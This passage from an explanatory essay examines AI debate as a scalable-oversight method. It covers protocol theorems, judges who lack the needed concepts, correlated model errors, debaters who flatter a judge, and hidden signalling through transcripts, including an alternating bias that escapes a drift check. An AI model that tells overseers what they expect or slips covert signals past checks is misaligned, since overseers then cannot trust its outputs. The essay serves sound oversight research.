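In the chain of 1,000 steps, making one random step faulty changes each step with probability 1/1,000 but always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000. The claim might instead be that most published studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so ρ is about 4.

The payments grow by a factor of ρ each round. If ρ is 4 and B understates a true claim by 40 percentage points, B has to be wrong by at least 10 points about some subclaim to stay consistent. An honest A knows the answers and picks that subclaim. Because the payments are now four times as large, B loses as much from a 10-point error as it would have lost from a 40-point error a round earlier. B can push the error down the tree but can't reduce the loss, and in the last round a human judgment exposes the error.

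The honest prover then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the minimum is 1/256 of a point. Against the right B, a prover who answers only half the questions correctly earns about half as much. This second result doesn't require stability, but an unstable true argument loses along with the false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for the protocol's usefulness but not its safety.

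The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability in terms of the probability of each subclaim given the others, rather than the probability of each on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision includes their correction.

The bound on the honest estimator's work also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims, q. It contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims and almost 11 billion for ten. The proof shows only that a good B exists. It builds B by repeatedly correcting B's probabilities wherever A can tell them from the truth, which requires knowing the truth, so nobody could build B this way. Training would have to find B by some other method.

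B also depends on A's strategy. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader, A, commits to a strategy and the follower, B, responds as well as possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating B several times for each update to A during training, so that A always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

In the comments on the post announcing *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if A knows where the flaw is and B doesn't. Irving replied that the two are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, and that without some guarantee that B knows what A knows, A could make arguments that B can't defend against. The protocol thus deals with flaws that neither side can find, but not with flaws that only the dishonest side can find.

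Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the result should change anyone's view of the problem much, because it does not solve the examples in the original post. The difficulty in those examples was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the new protocol rejects both. She saw some hope in the possibility that obfuscated arguments are rare. She wrote that it was "definitely plausible" that her recipe for constructing them would not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

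### Checking how sensitive the argument is

In 2026 Li and colleagues replaced the estimator's probabilities with random checks. A splits the claim into subclaims and states whether each one is true. The debaters agree beforehand on how those answers decide the claim, for example by majority vote. B can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case A loses immediately, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. At the end a person judges the remaining claim, and A wins if the judgment matches A's answer.

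Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ in the stability condition. B gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has total weight at least 1, and chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, which is ρ. B then picks one subclaim, with probability proportional to its weight. If A's answer is wrong, A's errors have total weight at least 1, so B picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

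Suppose a conclusion holds if a majority of 99 papers support it, and A claims that 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be bad to overturn the conclusion, so B gives each a weight of 1/17. Any 17 of them then add up to 1, and ρ, the total for all 66, is about 3.9. If the conclusion is false, a random pick from the 66 lands on a bad paper at least 17/66 of the time, or about 26 percent. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, each needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. For the argument of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000. Splitting that argument into three levels of ten doesn't help, because ρ is then 10 at each level and the three levels multiply to 1,000.

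A false answer survives each level of the debate with a probability of at most 1 − 1/ρ, so B catches it in a debate of d levels with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that probability is 1 in 64, and about 190 debates are enough to catch a lie 95 percent of the time. Exploring the whole tree, with 99 subclaims at each split, would mean checking 970,299 claims. Repeated debate saves this work only when the argument can tolerate errors, and the number of debates still grows exponentially with depth.

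If an honest A can find a suitable way to split the claim and can answer every subclaim, A wins every debate, whatever B does. B's checking method works against any strategy A uses, and it doesn't require B to know which subclaims are wrong. Honest play is therefore a dominant strategy for both, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. This guarantee holds on each individual question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. But a dishonest A still wins up to 63 of 64 debates in the example above, so training has to detect a small difference in win rate.

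B's silence about a subclaim is no longer evidence, since B picks at random and may have no opinion about the others. Both debaters accept the rule for combining the subclaims and the premise that the argument isn't too sensitive. A judge who sees one debate learns only that a random check found nothing wrong. The judge has reason to trust the unexamined subclaims only after many such debates, and that trust rests on sampling rather than on agreement between the debaters.

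### A lower bound on the number of questions

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that the people running the debate can ask for a verdict on any question but know nothing about how it is reached. Suppose the best way of splitting a claim has a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, and every question at the bottom is different. Then a checker must ask at least (1 − 2e) × ρ^d questions to be right with probability 1 − e.

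The proof starts from an argument with a true conclusion and looks at which bottom-level questions the checker tends to ask. There is a set of answers that the checker rarely asks about but that would overturn the conclusion if changed. A checker who asks m questions has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of the changed answers, and otherwise sees exactly the same answers as before. For the 1,000-step argument, the checker needs at least 900 questions to be right 95 percent of the time. The bound holds even if B is honest, cooperates with the judge and can see the whole tree.

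This total includes the questions B asks, so the bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, even though the judge answers only one question. Li and colleagues' protocol needs about ρ^d debates, each with one human judgment, so it matches the bound up to a modest factor.

The theorem does not rule out protocols that use what the debaters know about the subject. In the RSA example, the debaters know enough mathematics to tell quickly whether a step in the proof of the test is right, but they have no such shortcut for the claim that no factor lies below X. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could tell these cases apart and trust a long, fragile argument if the debaters would have noticed a flaw in it. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested requiring proofs that a computer can check and keeping debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Li and colleagues left open whether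 a protocol could exploit the fact that B can solve the same problems as A. They thought it implausible that anyone could look inside the black box, because this would mean reading the code that produces human judgments.

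## The perpetual motion box, where the judge lacks the concepts

The proofs about debate assume that a person can answer the last question once the debaters have narrowed the dispute far enough. They don't cover judges who lack a concept the question depends on. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) summarised their team's research, including its work on debate, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. In the comments, a forum writer called bhauth argued with Shah about judges who lack the concepts they need.

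bhauth began with two reasons why debates between people fail. People and neural networks can both sense that something is unlikely without being able to explain why, and a hunch like that can be more accurate than a worked-out argument for the opposite. A system that has to win by argument therefore loses some of what it knows. Shah strongly agreed, and said his team was thinking about how to deal with it.

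The other reason was that many arguments depend on how common something is, which can take too much work to check. Shah was less convinced, because a debater who knows that something is rare can tell the judge how it knows. To argue that snow is rare in Africa, he would point to weather records or the Equator rather than visit random places at random times to look for snow. bhauth replied with an example in which the judge couldn't use the debater's reasons.

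### The box

An inventor shows off a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever. The opponent says perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss judging between them has never come across that idea or the reasoning behind it. The inventor plugs something in, the box powers it, and the boss is very impressed.

The demonstration proves almost nothing, because a car battery hidden in the box holds roughly 600 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for about 60 hours. But a boss who doesn't know that electricity has to come from somewhere has no reason to ask what is in the box.

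bhauth understood doubly-efficient debate to mean sampling possible machines to see whether any of them runs forever. The inventor could then point to the sun and the stars, which have shone for as long as anyone has watched. The boss would need some physics to see why a star doesn't count, and nobody can wait for one to burn out. Shah thought the protocol would work differently, with the debaters arguing about what the boss would conclude after thinking for a long time.

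He also saw several ways for the opponent to win. The opponent could argue that the demonstration is weak evidence, so the boss should think it quite possible that the box makes some electricity but not an endless amount. The opponent may also know the trick, since both sides in AI debate should be copies of one system with the same information. If the inventor knows about a hidden battery, the opponent should too.

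Shah accepted that the debate won't expose the mistake if the inventor sincerely believes in the box, but he considered that outside the debate's purpose, which is to get the best answer the AI has. He also accepted that the opponent has no trick to point out if both debaters know from theory that the box can't work but neither knows what is wrong with this particular one.

His main answer was that the opponent could break the claim down until the two sides disagreed about the result of an experiment the boss could run. bhauth didn't think this was possible. To conclude from a practical number of experiments that no such machine can work, you need abstractions such as potential energy and entropy. Someone who has them can see that a falling weight and a spinning magnet obey the same law, so a test of one is evidence about the other. Without them, the boss would have to consider every type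 of machine separately.

Shah agreed with this but didn't see why it mattered, since debate doesn't require the boss to reach the general conclusion.

### Four claims and one dispute

To show what he meant, Shah broke the opponent's case into four claims:

1. Nothing creates or destroys energy, which only changes from one form to another.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box has no infinite source of energy.
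4. The three claims above imply that the box can't produce infinite electricity.

The inventor has to say which of these are wrong. One of the disputed claims is then picked at random, and the debate continues on that claim alone. Suppose the inventor says the box does have an infinite source of energy. The opponent might reply that the source is a battery. The boss can settle this by opening the box or leaving the lamp on for a few days, without having to decide whether electricity is a form of energy.

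Shah also considered an inventor who denies that energy is conserved. The opponent would say that many tests support the principle, that scientists overwhelmingly accept it, that there are strong theoretical reasons for it, and that all this justifies great confidence. The inventor would again have to dispute something specific. If the inventor disputed the scientific consensus, the boss could ask some physicists. Shah thought it quite plausible that such a debate would reach something concrete fairly quickly, though he expected obfuscated arguments to cause trouble.

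At the end, the boss still doesn't know why perpetual motion machines are impossible. Shah thinks an important aim of debate is to let people oversee claims they don't understand. The judge decides who wins without addressing the other claims, so the judge doesn't need to understand them.

The boss can rely on "electricity is a form of energy" because the inventor had a reason to dispute it and didn't. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a stricter kind of debate. The judge should rule with high confidence only after receiving a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer, and debaters should back factual claims with evidence such as scientific papers or code the judge can run. Under those rules, the boss would have to understand the physics or leave the question open. That protects the boss from false claims that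 both debaters accept, but gives up the advantage Shah wanted.

### Words the judge can't grasp

Shah's appeal to the scientific consensus works because the boss already trusts scientists. A debater far more capable than any human might know things that no authority the boss trusts has accepted, so bhauth wanted to rule out appeals to authority. Shah thought a larger debate would probably still work without them, but he found it harder to say how it would go because he didn't know in enough detail why physicists believe in the conservation of energy. His example therefore leaves out the argument that would replace the boss's trust in scientists.

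More importantly, bhauth wanted to consider a boss who can't learn the concepts at all. If the boss asks what energy is and nobody can explain it, the boss knows that both debaters accept a certain sentence but doesn't know what the sentence means.

bhauth also pointed out that the first claim isn't correct as worded, because of E = mc². Mass can turn into other forms of energy, and physicists keep the law by counting mass as energy too. On that reading, a 20-kilogram box contains enough energy to run a 10-watt lamp for 5.7 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. It still couldn't run forever, but no test the boss could carry out would show this. The inventor and the opponent might both accept the first claim with different meanings of "energy" in mind, and the boss would have no way of noticing.

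Shah replied that he didn't much care whether debate could handle a judge who can never understand the concepts. Debate that works for arbitrarily capable systems depends on what he called a universality assumption, which rules out such a judge. Even if that assumption is false, he didn't expect debaters to have concepts that judges couldn't understand after unlimited time and explanation.

bhauth was surprised, since gaps like this already cause arguments between people to fail. There was one, bhauth thought, for every 35 IQ points. About one person in a hundred scores that far above the average, so an average judge would be unable to follow some of the concepts of one person in every hundred. Shah answered that people who disagree have far less time and explanation than he was assuming. They also usually try to make each other understand, which the theory of debate doesn't require.

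bhauth gave no source for the figure, and Shah gave no evidence that longer explanations would close the gap. The iceberg debates that Barnes and colleagues ran don't settle this either, because the debaters had only a few hundred characters in which to explain displacement to a lay judge. An experiment would have to give judges much more time and see whether some still failed.

The disagreement matters even if any concept can be taught, because the teaching may take too long. In its summary, Google DeepMind acknowledges a similar weakness in doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side's work grows with the length of the argument that a human can judge. A physicist can dismiss the box in one sentence about energy, but the same argument for the boss has to include a course in physics or a very long list of machines.

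### Keeping the gap small

Shah's other answer was to avoid large gaps between the judge and the debaters. He wanted to bootstrap alignment, using systems that people already trust to help oversee slightly more capable ones.

Another commenter agreed with bhauth that large gaps are dangerous and suggested a way to make them smaller. Developers could train one strong model and weaken it by adding controlled amounts of noise to its internal activations. Less noise would give a stronger model, so they could make as many intermediate judges as they needed. The commenter thought that without something like this, jumps in capability between versions of a model would defeat various schemes for monitoring the models.

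bhauth thought smaller steps were worth considering but suspected that they wouldn't help much. As a model improves, parts of it can change abruptly from one way of working to another, so a small increase in capability may produce a large change in behaviour. If concepts arrive like this, a judge only slightly weaker than the debaters may still lack the one concept the debate depends on. Adding noise also does nothing about the gap between a person and the first model in the chain. That model has to be simple enough for people to oversee directly, and every later judgment depends on it.

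Shah's remaining reply doesn't need a judge who understands physics. The opponent can cross-examine a copy of the inventor that has no stake in the box, and show the boss that the copy agrees perpetual motion is impossible. bhauth objected that the opponent is a copy of the same AI, so the same would be true of both. Shah replied that only the dishonest side changes its answer to suit the context.

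bhauth then asked why anyone would need a debate if they already had an honest strategy, since they could simply ask it. But Shah wasn't assuming that an honest debater already exists. The theorems aim to show that honest answers win under certain rules, and he expected training under those rules to produce them. bhauth's reply was harder to answer. Training would now reward both winning the assigned side and keeping a consistent position on the smaller claims, and it isn't clear how much each inconsistency should cost, especially if several of those claims depend on the same one.

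By then bhauth had said their main disagreement was about the size of the gap. Both agreed that the boss lacked the abstractions needed to reach the general conclusion, but only Shah thought a judge could do without them.

### What the boss has to understand

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Cat-Belling Problems*, recalls a man on a 1990s mailing list who had designed a spaceship drive that pushed nothing backwards. When others pointed out the flaw, he said that he had added "compensators" and had a private spreadsheet to prove that they worked. Yudkowsky argues that the spreadsheet had to contain an error, because every known interaction conserves momentum, so the total change is zero however many interactions are added up.

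Energy works the same way, and that could help the opponent even when neither debater knows how the box works. Suppose the inventor claims the box puts out 10 watts and takes in nothing. The opponent asks the inventor to divide the box into two parts and say how much power passes between them. If the back sends 4 watts to the front, the back puts out 4 watts more than it takes in, and the front puts out 6 watts more than it takes in. Whatever figure the inventor gives, the two surpluses add up to 10 watts, so one of the parts has a surplus of at least 5.

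The debate moves to that part and divides it again. After four rounds, the inventor is defending the claim that one small part of the box has a surplus of at least 0.6 watts. The boss can put a meter on that part, or open it and find a battery. The opponent needed the concept of energy to know that this method would work, but the boss only needs to read a meter and compare numbers.

Shah's fourth claim, that the box can't work if the other three claims are true, is harder for the boss to judge. A story in Yudkowsky's essay shows why. Carl Feynman remembers his father, the physicist Richard Feynman, receiving a proposal for a machine that would take heat from the air and use it to run a generator. The builders had finished half of it, which worked as far as they could test it, and wanted investors to pay for the rest. After carefully studying the very complicated plans, father and son found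 that the unbuilt half included a part that was supposed to take in warm refrigerant and cool air and give out hot refrigerant and cold air.

This machine doesn't create energy. If it powers a lamp, the lamp warms the room and the machine can take the same heat out of the air again. Its inventor could accept that energy is conserved, that electricity is energy and that the machine has no infinite source of energy, and still correctly deny that these claims rule it out. The second law of thermodynamics does rule it out, because the law implies that heat doesn't flow from cold things to warm things by itself. Shah's four claims don't include it.

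A boss who knows nothing about energy might check Shah's fourth claim by treating energy as an unknown substance. If nobody can make the substance and the box has a limited amount, the box must eventually run out. This argument looks sound but assumes that the box can't use the same energy twice, so the boss would wrongly rule for the opponent on the disputed claim, although the box doesn't work. An honest opponent would have to add a claim about heat, which the boss could understand from knowing that a warm drink doesn't get hotter by cooling the room.

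So the boss can accept an agreed claim without understanding it, provided the debaters had good reason to challenge it if it was false. If the debaters also agree that the conclusion follows from the agreed claims, the boss can accept that too. But if they dispute whether it follows, the boss has to understand the agreed claims well enough to see which possibilities they don't rule out. The boss must also understand the claim on which the debate ends.

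Without that understanding, more judges may not help. In a debate at a conference in August 2026, transcribed by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky asked Irving how debate could be reliable if human judges tend to make the same mistakes. Adding judges can cancel out random errors, but a hundred bosses who all find a glowing lamp convincing will all choose the inventor. Yudkowsky asked what judges need that coin flips lack, if not freedom from bias. By his account, Irving called it a good question and said he might need to get back to him.

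One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay answered that judgments need to carry some information about which answer is correct. That is necessary, but a majority vote still fails if most judges are wrong. Another commenter pointed to a method that picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which can find the truth when only a minority knows it. It can't do this if none of the judges has the concept.

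Irving had already been working on the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists "good human input" among the things debate needs to work. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving name systematic human error as a weak point and suggest changes to the protocol that would partly reduce it. They write that the usual models assume people don't make too many errors in unknown places. If the boss lacks a concept, his errors will cluster on the questions that depend on it, and the inventor has an incentive to steer the debate toward those questions.

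## When both debaters accept something false or select among true claims

Debaters who lack the same concept can make the same mistakes, just as judges do. If both debaters believe a false claim, neither has a reason to challenge it, and the judge accepts it as a premise. A debater can also mislead the judge using only true premises, by choosing which truths to mention. Assuming that one debater is honest doesn't solve either problem, since an honest debater can be mistaken or selective.

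### How often models share a mistake

In the 2020 thread on judging, Demski and Shah discussed what to do when both debaters give the same answer to the original question. Shah suggested discarding the question or drawing new answers. Demski replied that if such questions were discarded, the debaters would get no training on them. He thought agreement "isn't a great signal" that they had found a good answer, because both debaters are the same neural network and may agree from the start. Shah expected standard training techniques, such as a bonus for varied answers, to solve this, and Demski thought some version probably would. But such a bonus only makes the debaters defend different answers, and gives them no reason to doubt a premise they both believe.

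Several groups have since measured how often models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

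Debaters are usually copies of one model. Althoubi (2026) examined this case in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, running two sizes of Qwen3 eight times each on every problem, with reasoning on and with it off. On multiple-choice tests, two wrong answers to the same question matched 74 to 77 percent of the time with reasoning on and 59 to 65 percent with it off. On competition problems whose answer could be any whole number up to 999, they matched only 19 to 26 percent of the time, even with reasoning on. Copies are therefore less likely to agree on a wrong number than on a wrong option from a short list. But a debater can only accept or challenge an opponent's claim, so two copies that both think a false claim is true will always agree on it.

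### What an agreed claim is worth

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. The models were right about 92 percent of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones.

If two models are each wrong about 8 percent of claims and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same claim 0.64 percent of the time (0.08 × 0.08). If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, that rises to about 4.8 percent (0.0064 + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92). Both are then right about 88.8 percent of the time, so they agree on about 93.5 percent of claims and are right about roughly 95 percent of those. A judge who was 92 percent confident in one model's answer should therefore become about 95 percent confident on learning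 that the other agrees. Unrelated errors would justify 99 percent confidence.

The difference grows when a conclusion needs several agreed claims. The last column below assumes that errors on different claims are unrelated.

| Correlation between the debaters' errors | Chance that one agreed claim is true | Chance that ten agreed claims are all true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 93% |
| 0.56 | 94.9% | 59% |
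| 1 | 92% | 43% |

These figures are only a guide. Debaters are far more than 92 percent reliable on easy premises, such as the number of primes up to 5. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, because models that all answer correctly will all disagree with a wrong key. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by randomly reversing up to 10 percent of the key for a panel of five weaker models, each prompted in two ways, and the correlation barely changed. But the strongest models err on so few questions that a few mistakes in the key would matter more.

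A debater also differs from a model that gives a second opinion, because it earns a reward for finding a flaw. That incentive may make it look harder, but none of these measurements includes one. The incentive can't help if finding the flaw requires knowledge the model lacks. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) argues that discussion among three agents that all run on GPT-5.5 can draw attention to overlooked details but can't supply a missing source.

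On hard questions, agreement between copies can be nearly worthless as evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80 percent of its answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. Newer models get many more of these questions right, but their remaining errors are more alike. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models that were right 66 percent of the time had an error correlation of only 0.20.

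Cross-examination doesn't expose such errors either, because a model tends to repeat a sincere mistake each time it is asked. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models made few mistakes on an official law-school admission test and repeated the same ones in all five attempts.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a whole panel of models agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 science problems. The researchers judged four of the six to be real shared errors, each of which came from a common convention or rule of thumb. For example, on a question about enthalpy of formation, the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms, every model followed the convention of giving the figure per mole. When both debaters have the same convention in mind, neither thinks to question it, whereas in the iceberg debates an honest opponent could notice that "displacement" had two meanings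 and ask which one the other debater meant.

### Whether a different opponent helps

Shah's reply about the perpetual motion box was that debate aims only at the best answer the AI has. This also applies to errors both debaters share. That seems a fair limit on what to expect of debate, but it means the judge learns from an agreed premise only that the AI believes it, even though the judge is instructed to take it as true.

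Using different models as debaters could give the pair more combined knowledge than two copies of one model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. In a debate, a model that would have been outvoted would have a reason to challenge the false claim, which would give the judge a dispute to settle.

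Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, worked out a theory of how much debaters gain from knowing different things. Young represents what each model knows as a set of directions in a space of possible answers. If s is the best score the better model can reach alone, and v measures the useful knowledge that only the other model has, then

gain from debate = √(s² + v²) − s.

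Two copies of one model have no private knowledge relative to each other (v = 0), so they gain nothing. If s is 0.6, a v of 0.1 adds 0.008 to the score, while a v of 0.6 adds 0.25, about thirty times as much.

Young concludes that debate between copies is a degenerate case, and that the earlier theorems matter in practice only when the debaters' knowledge differs. That seems too strong, because Young's judge scores every answer perfectly, so the model has no lies for an opponent to expose. In the other theories, exposing lies is the main reason to have an opponent. The debaters should then know the same things, which is why Barnes and colleagues used copies. An opponent with different knowledge is more likely to catch an error that copies would share, but less likely to catch a lie about something only the other debater knows.

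Young also shows that competition can keep debaters from combining what they know. If the best answer needs a contribution from each debater, and each earns a bonus for arguing only for its own side, both contribute only when the bonus is smaller than what the combined answer adds over the one they reach separately. This matters for AI debate because debaters are rewarded only for winning.

Models that are different enough are also hard to find. On the same test, Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Larger panels don't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found they carried about as much information as two independent voters. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent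 of the time, while those of nine independent voters would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one was much lower, at 0.07. Agreement from the weaker model, which is right only 66 percent of the time, would therefore raise the judge's confidence from 92 to about 94 percent, almost as much as agreement from a second leading model would. But the two models would disagree on about a third of all claims, and the weaker one would be wrong in roughly seven of every eight disagreements. The judge would have many more disputes to settle, most of them over true claims.

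A judge who weighed each premise on its merits, as Demski proposed, would sometimes catch a shared error that a judge relying only on shared premises would miss. To catch it, the judge must know something the debaters don't, such as a local regulation, and a weak judge seldom will. For most shared errors, the only extra harm from relying on shared premises is that the judge becomes too confident.

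### Debaters who tell the judge what the judge expects

Debaters may also agree on a claim that neither believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's beliefs affect what it argues. In earlier experiments, a debater counted as lying if it defended the wrong answer, but a debater who believes a wrong answer isn't lying and may argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the right one.

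Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four models for their views: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. Before a debate, a model read a description of a judge whose values conflicted with its own and chose a side to defend. In one case, a model that had put duty above retribution read about a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

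When the models read a description of the judge, they often abandoned their own view for the one the judge would presumably hold, but they rarely did so without a description. The GPT models switched more often when they expected an opponent, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where a single model argues before the judge.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which supports the hope that lying is harder than telling the truth. But when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for each side, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as in people, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI.

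The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and given no personality. It still chose the same side of a question in about 85 percent of its verdicts when Carro and colleagues varied the debaters and their order. They took this as a sign that its own opinions strongly influenced its decisions.

The study let models choose a side for the whole debate and did not examine which smaller claims they accepted, but the same incentive applies to premises. A debater who challenges something the judge firmly believes has to change the judge's mind or lose, so both debaters may leave the belief unchallenged even when they know it is false. Shah's reply doesn't cover this case, because the judge doesn't get the AI's best answer. A copy of either debater might say what it really thinks under cross-examination, but neither debater gains by asking. The judge, who already believed the claim,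 then also takes the debaters' silence as confirmation.

### Choosing among true claims

Even when every statement in a debate is true, a debater can steer the judge by choosing which ones to make. In the feature debates of Kovařík and Carey, this selection can lead to a wrong verdict if the answer depends on more features than the debaters have time to reveal. Holland and colleagues model a debater who wins honestly and gets a correct verdict.

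In their example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater proves that it is, but picks evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The opponent gains nothing by challenging this evidence, because it is true, or by mentioning what the debater left out, because that wouldn't change the verdict.

For this to happen, the question must have many sufficient arguments, the debater must have some further aim, and someone must draw conclusions from the transcript beyond the verdict. Holland and colleagues measure the effect by mutual information:

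disclosure = I(Q; what the judge sees | the question).

Here Q is a hidden fact, such as whether the bridge's owners neglected it. The formula measures, in bits, how much the transcript reduces uncertainty about Q. The result is zero if the transcript gives no information about Q, and one bit if it settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

A correct answer can unintentionally reveal other information. Suppose a list has four marked entries, three in one half and one in the other, and the task is to find any marked entry. A random search always gives a correct answer, but three times out of four that answer is in the fuller half, so it lowers the uncertainty about which half is fuller from 1 bit to about 0.81 bits. A debater who knows which half is fuller can strengthen the hint by searching there more often.

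To measure how such hints build up, Holland and colleagues use doubly-efficient debate, in which A states a probability at every step and a random draw turns it into a recorded bit. A honestly estimates each probability, then adds a small amount Δ if Q is true and subtracts it if Q is false. The judge therefore sees slightly more ones in the first case and slightly fewer in the second. They prove that the disclosure is at least proportional to

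h × min(1, Δ² × T),

where h is the initial uncertainty about Q and T is the number of steps. Twice as many steps disclose about twice as much, and twice the bias about four times as much, until Q is fully revealed.

The verdict barely changes as long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is the protocol's precision setting. For a computation with a stability constant of 1, d is 150 and the limit is 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points. B objects only to gaps of 1/300 or more, so it will almost never object. A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation outputs yes.

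Suppose each bit would be equally likely to be 0 or 1 without the bias, and an observer guesses Q from whether most bits are 1. With a bias of 1/2400, the guess is right 51 percent of the time after a thousand steps, 80 percent after a million and 98 percent after six million. The protocol saves human effort only above about 20 million questions, so any debate that saves effort is long enough to reveal Q if opinion on those questions is fairly evenly split. The theorem excludes nearly certain steps, which leave little room for bias.

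The result shows how much a debater can signal through a correct debate, but not whether the judge ends up misled. If A reversed the signal every time, so that ones meant Q was false, the mutual information would be the same. But an observer who expected ones to mean Q was true would end up believing something false. Holland and colleagues mention an alternative that compares the judge's final beliefs with the ones the debater wants the judge to hold, but they don't analyse it.

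### Checking for a steady bias

Their partial remedy lets B object to a pattern as well as to a single step, by claiming that A's probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last W steps. The judge averages the differences between A's probabilities and real human answers, and rules against A if the average is at least 1/(4d√W). A debater with a steady bias of 1/(d√W) or more then wins at most one time in 150, while an unbiased debater with the correct answer still wins at least three times in five.

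With d = 150, a window of 256 steps is enough to detect the bias of 1/2400. But the judge needs W times as many human answers to measure an average √W times more precisely. Checking a single step takes about 20 million answers, so a window of 256 takes about 5 billion. Smaller biases still go undetected, though they need longer debates to reveal as much. A window as long as the debate would leave almost nothing to disclose, but the judge would have to check every step, which the debate was meant to avoid.

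Holland and colleagues say that the remedy limits the strategy they studied but doesn't guarantee that a transcript contains no other signals. For instance, a debater could raise its probabilities on odd-numbered steps and lower them on even-numbered ones. The average difference would be zero, but an observer who knew the pattern could still read the signal.

The shared-premise rule makes selection easier because the judge treats unchallenged claims as settled and has no reason to ask what the debaters left out. Selection does less damage if the judge reads only the disputed step, since the hints are spread over the steps that B accepted. Holland and colleagues suggest investigating restricted access to the transcript, among other measures. Judges in the OpenAI physics debates couldn't have worked that way, because they needed the earlier rounds to understand what the words in the last one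 meant.

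## Debates about a text only the debaters can read

When two debaters agree on a claim, the judge usually has to trust their knowledge and honesty, but a computer can check some premises. In a series of experiments that began in 2023, two debaters argue about a short story that the judge hasn't read. They can quote the story, and software marks each quotation that matches the text. Neither debater can deny that a marked quotation is in the story, so its presence there is a shared premise even if one of them is lying. They can still disagree about what the quotation means.

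In other respects these debates are further from the shared-premises rule. Nobody tells the judges to accept unchallenged claims, and there is no recursion. The judges read everything the debaters wrote and rule on the whole question.

Barnes and colleagues had moved from texts to physics, but texts make for easier experiments. Julian Michael, who worked on two of these studies, explains why in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Researchers want to know whether debate would help people judge questions that no human can answer, but nobody could check those verdicts. So they choose questions that experts can answer, and see whether debate brings a non-expert up to the experts' level. Anyone who has read a story counts as an expert on it.

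### What a matching quotation settles

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes Reba, who looks forward to a good-sized community once they can have more than one child. The other says they hope to make money, and quotes Grampa, who made a hundred million dollars and accuses his relatives of waiting for him to die.

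Both quotations are genuine, and neither debater disputes them. The first debater replies that Grampa is only airing a personal grievance, and the second replies that Reba is only talking about having babies. The software can't help the judge choose between these readings. It can confirm that Grampa says his line in the story, but not that he is telling the truth.

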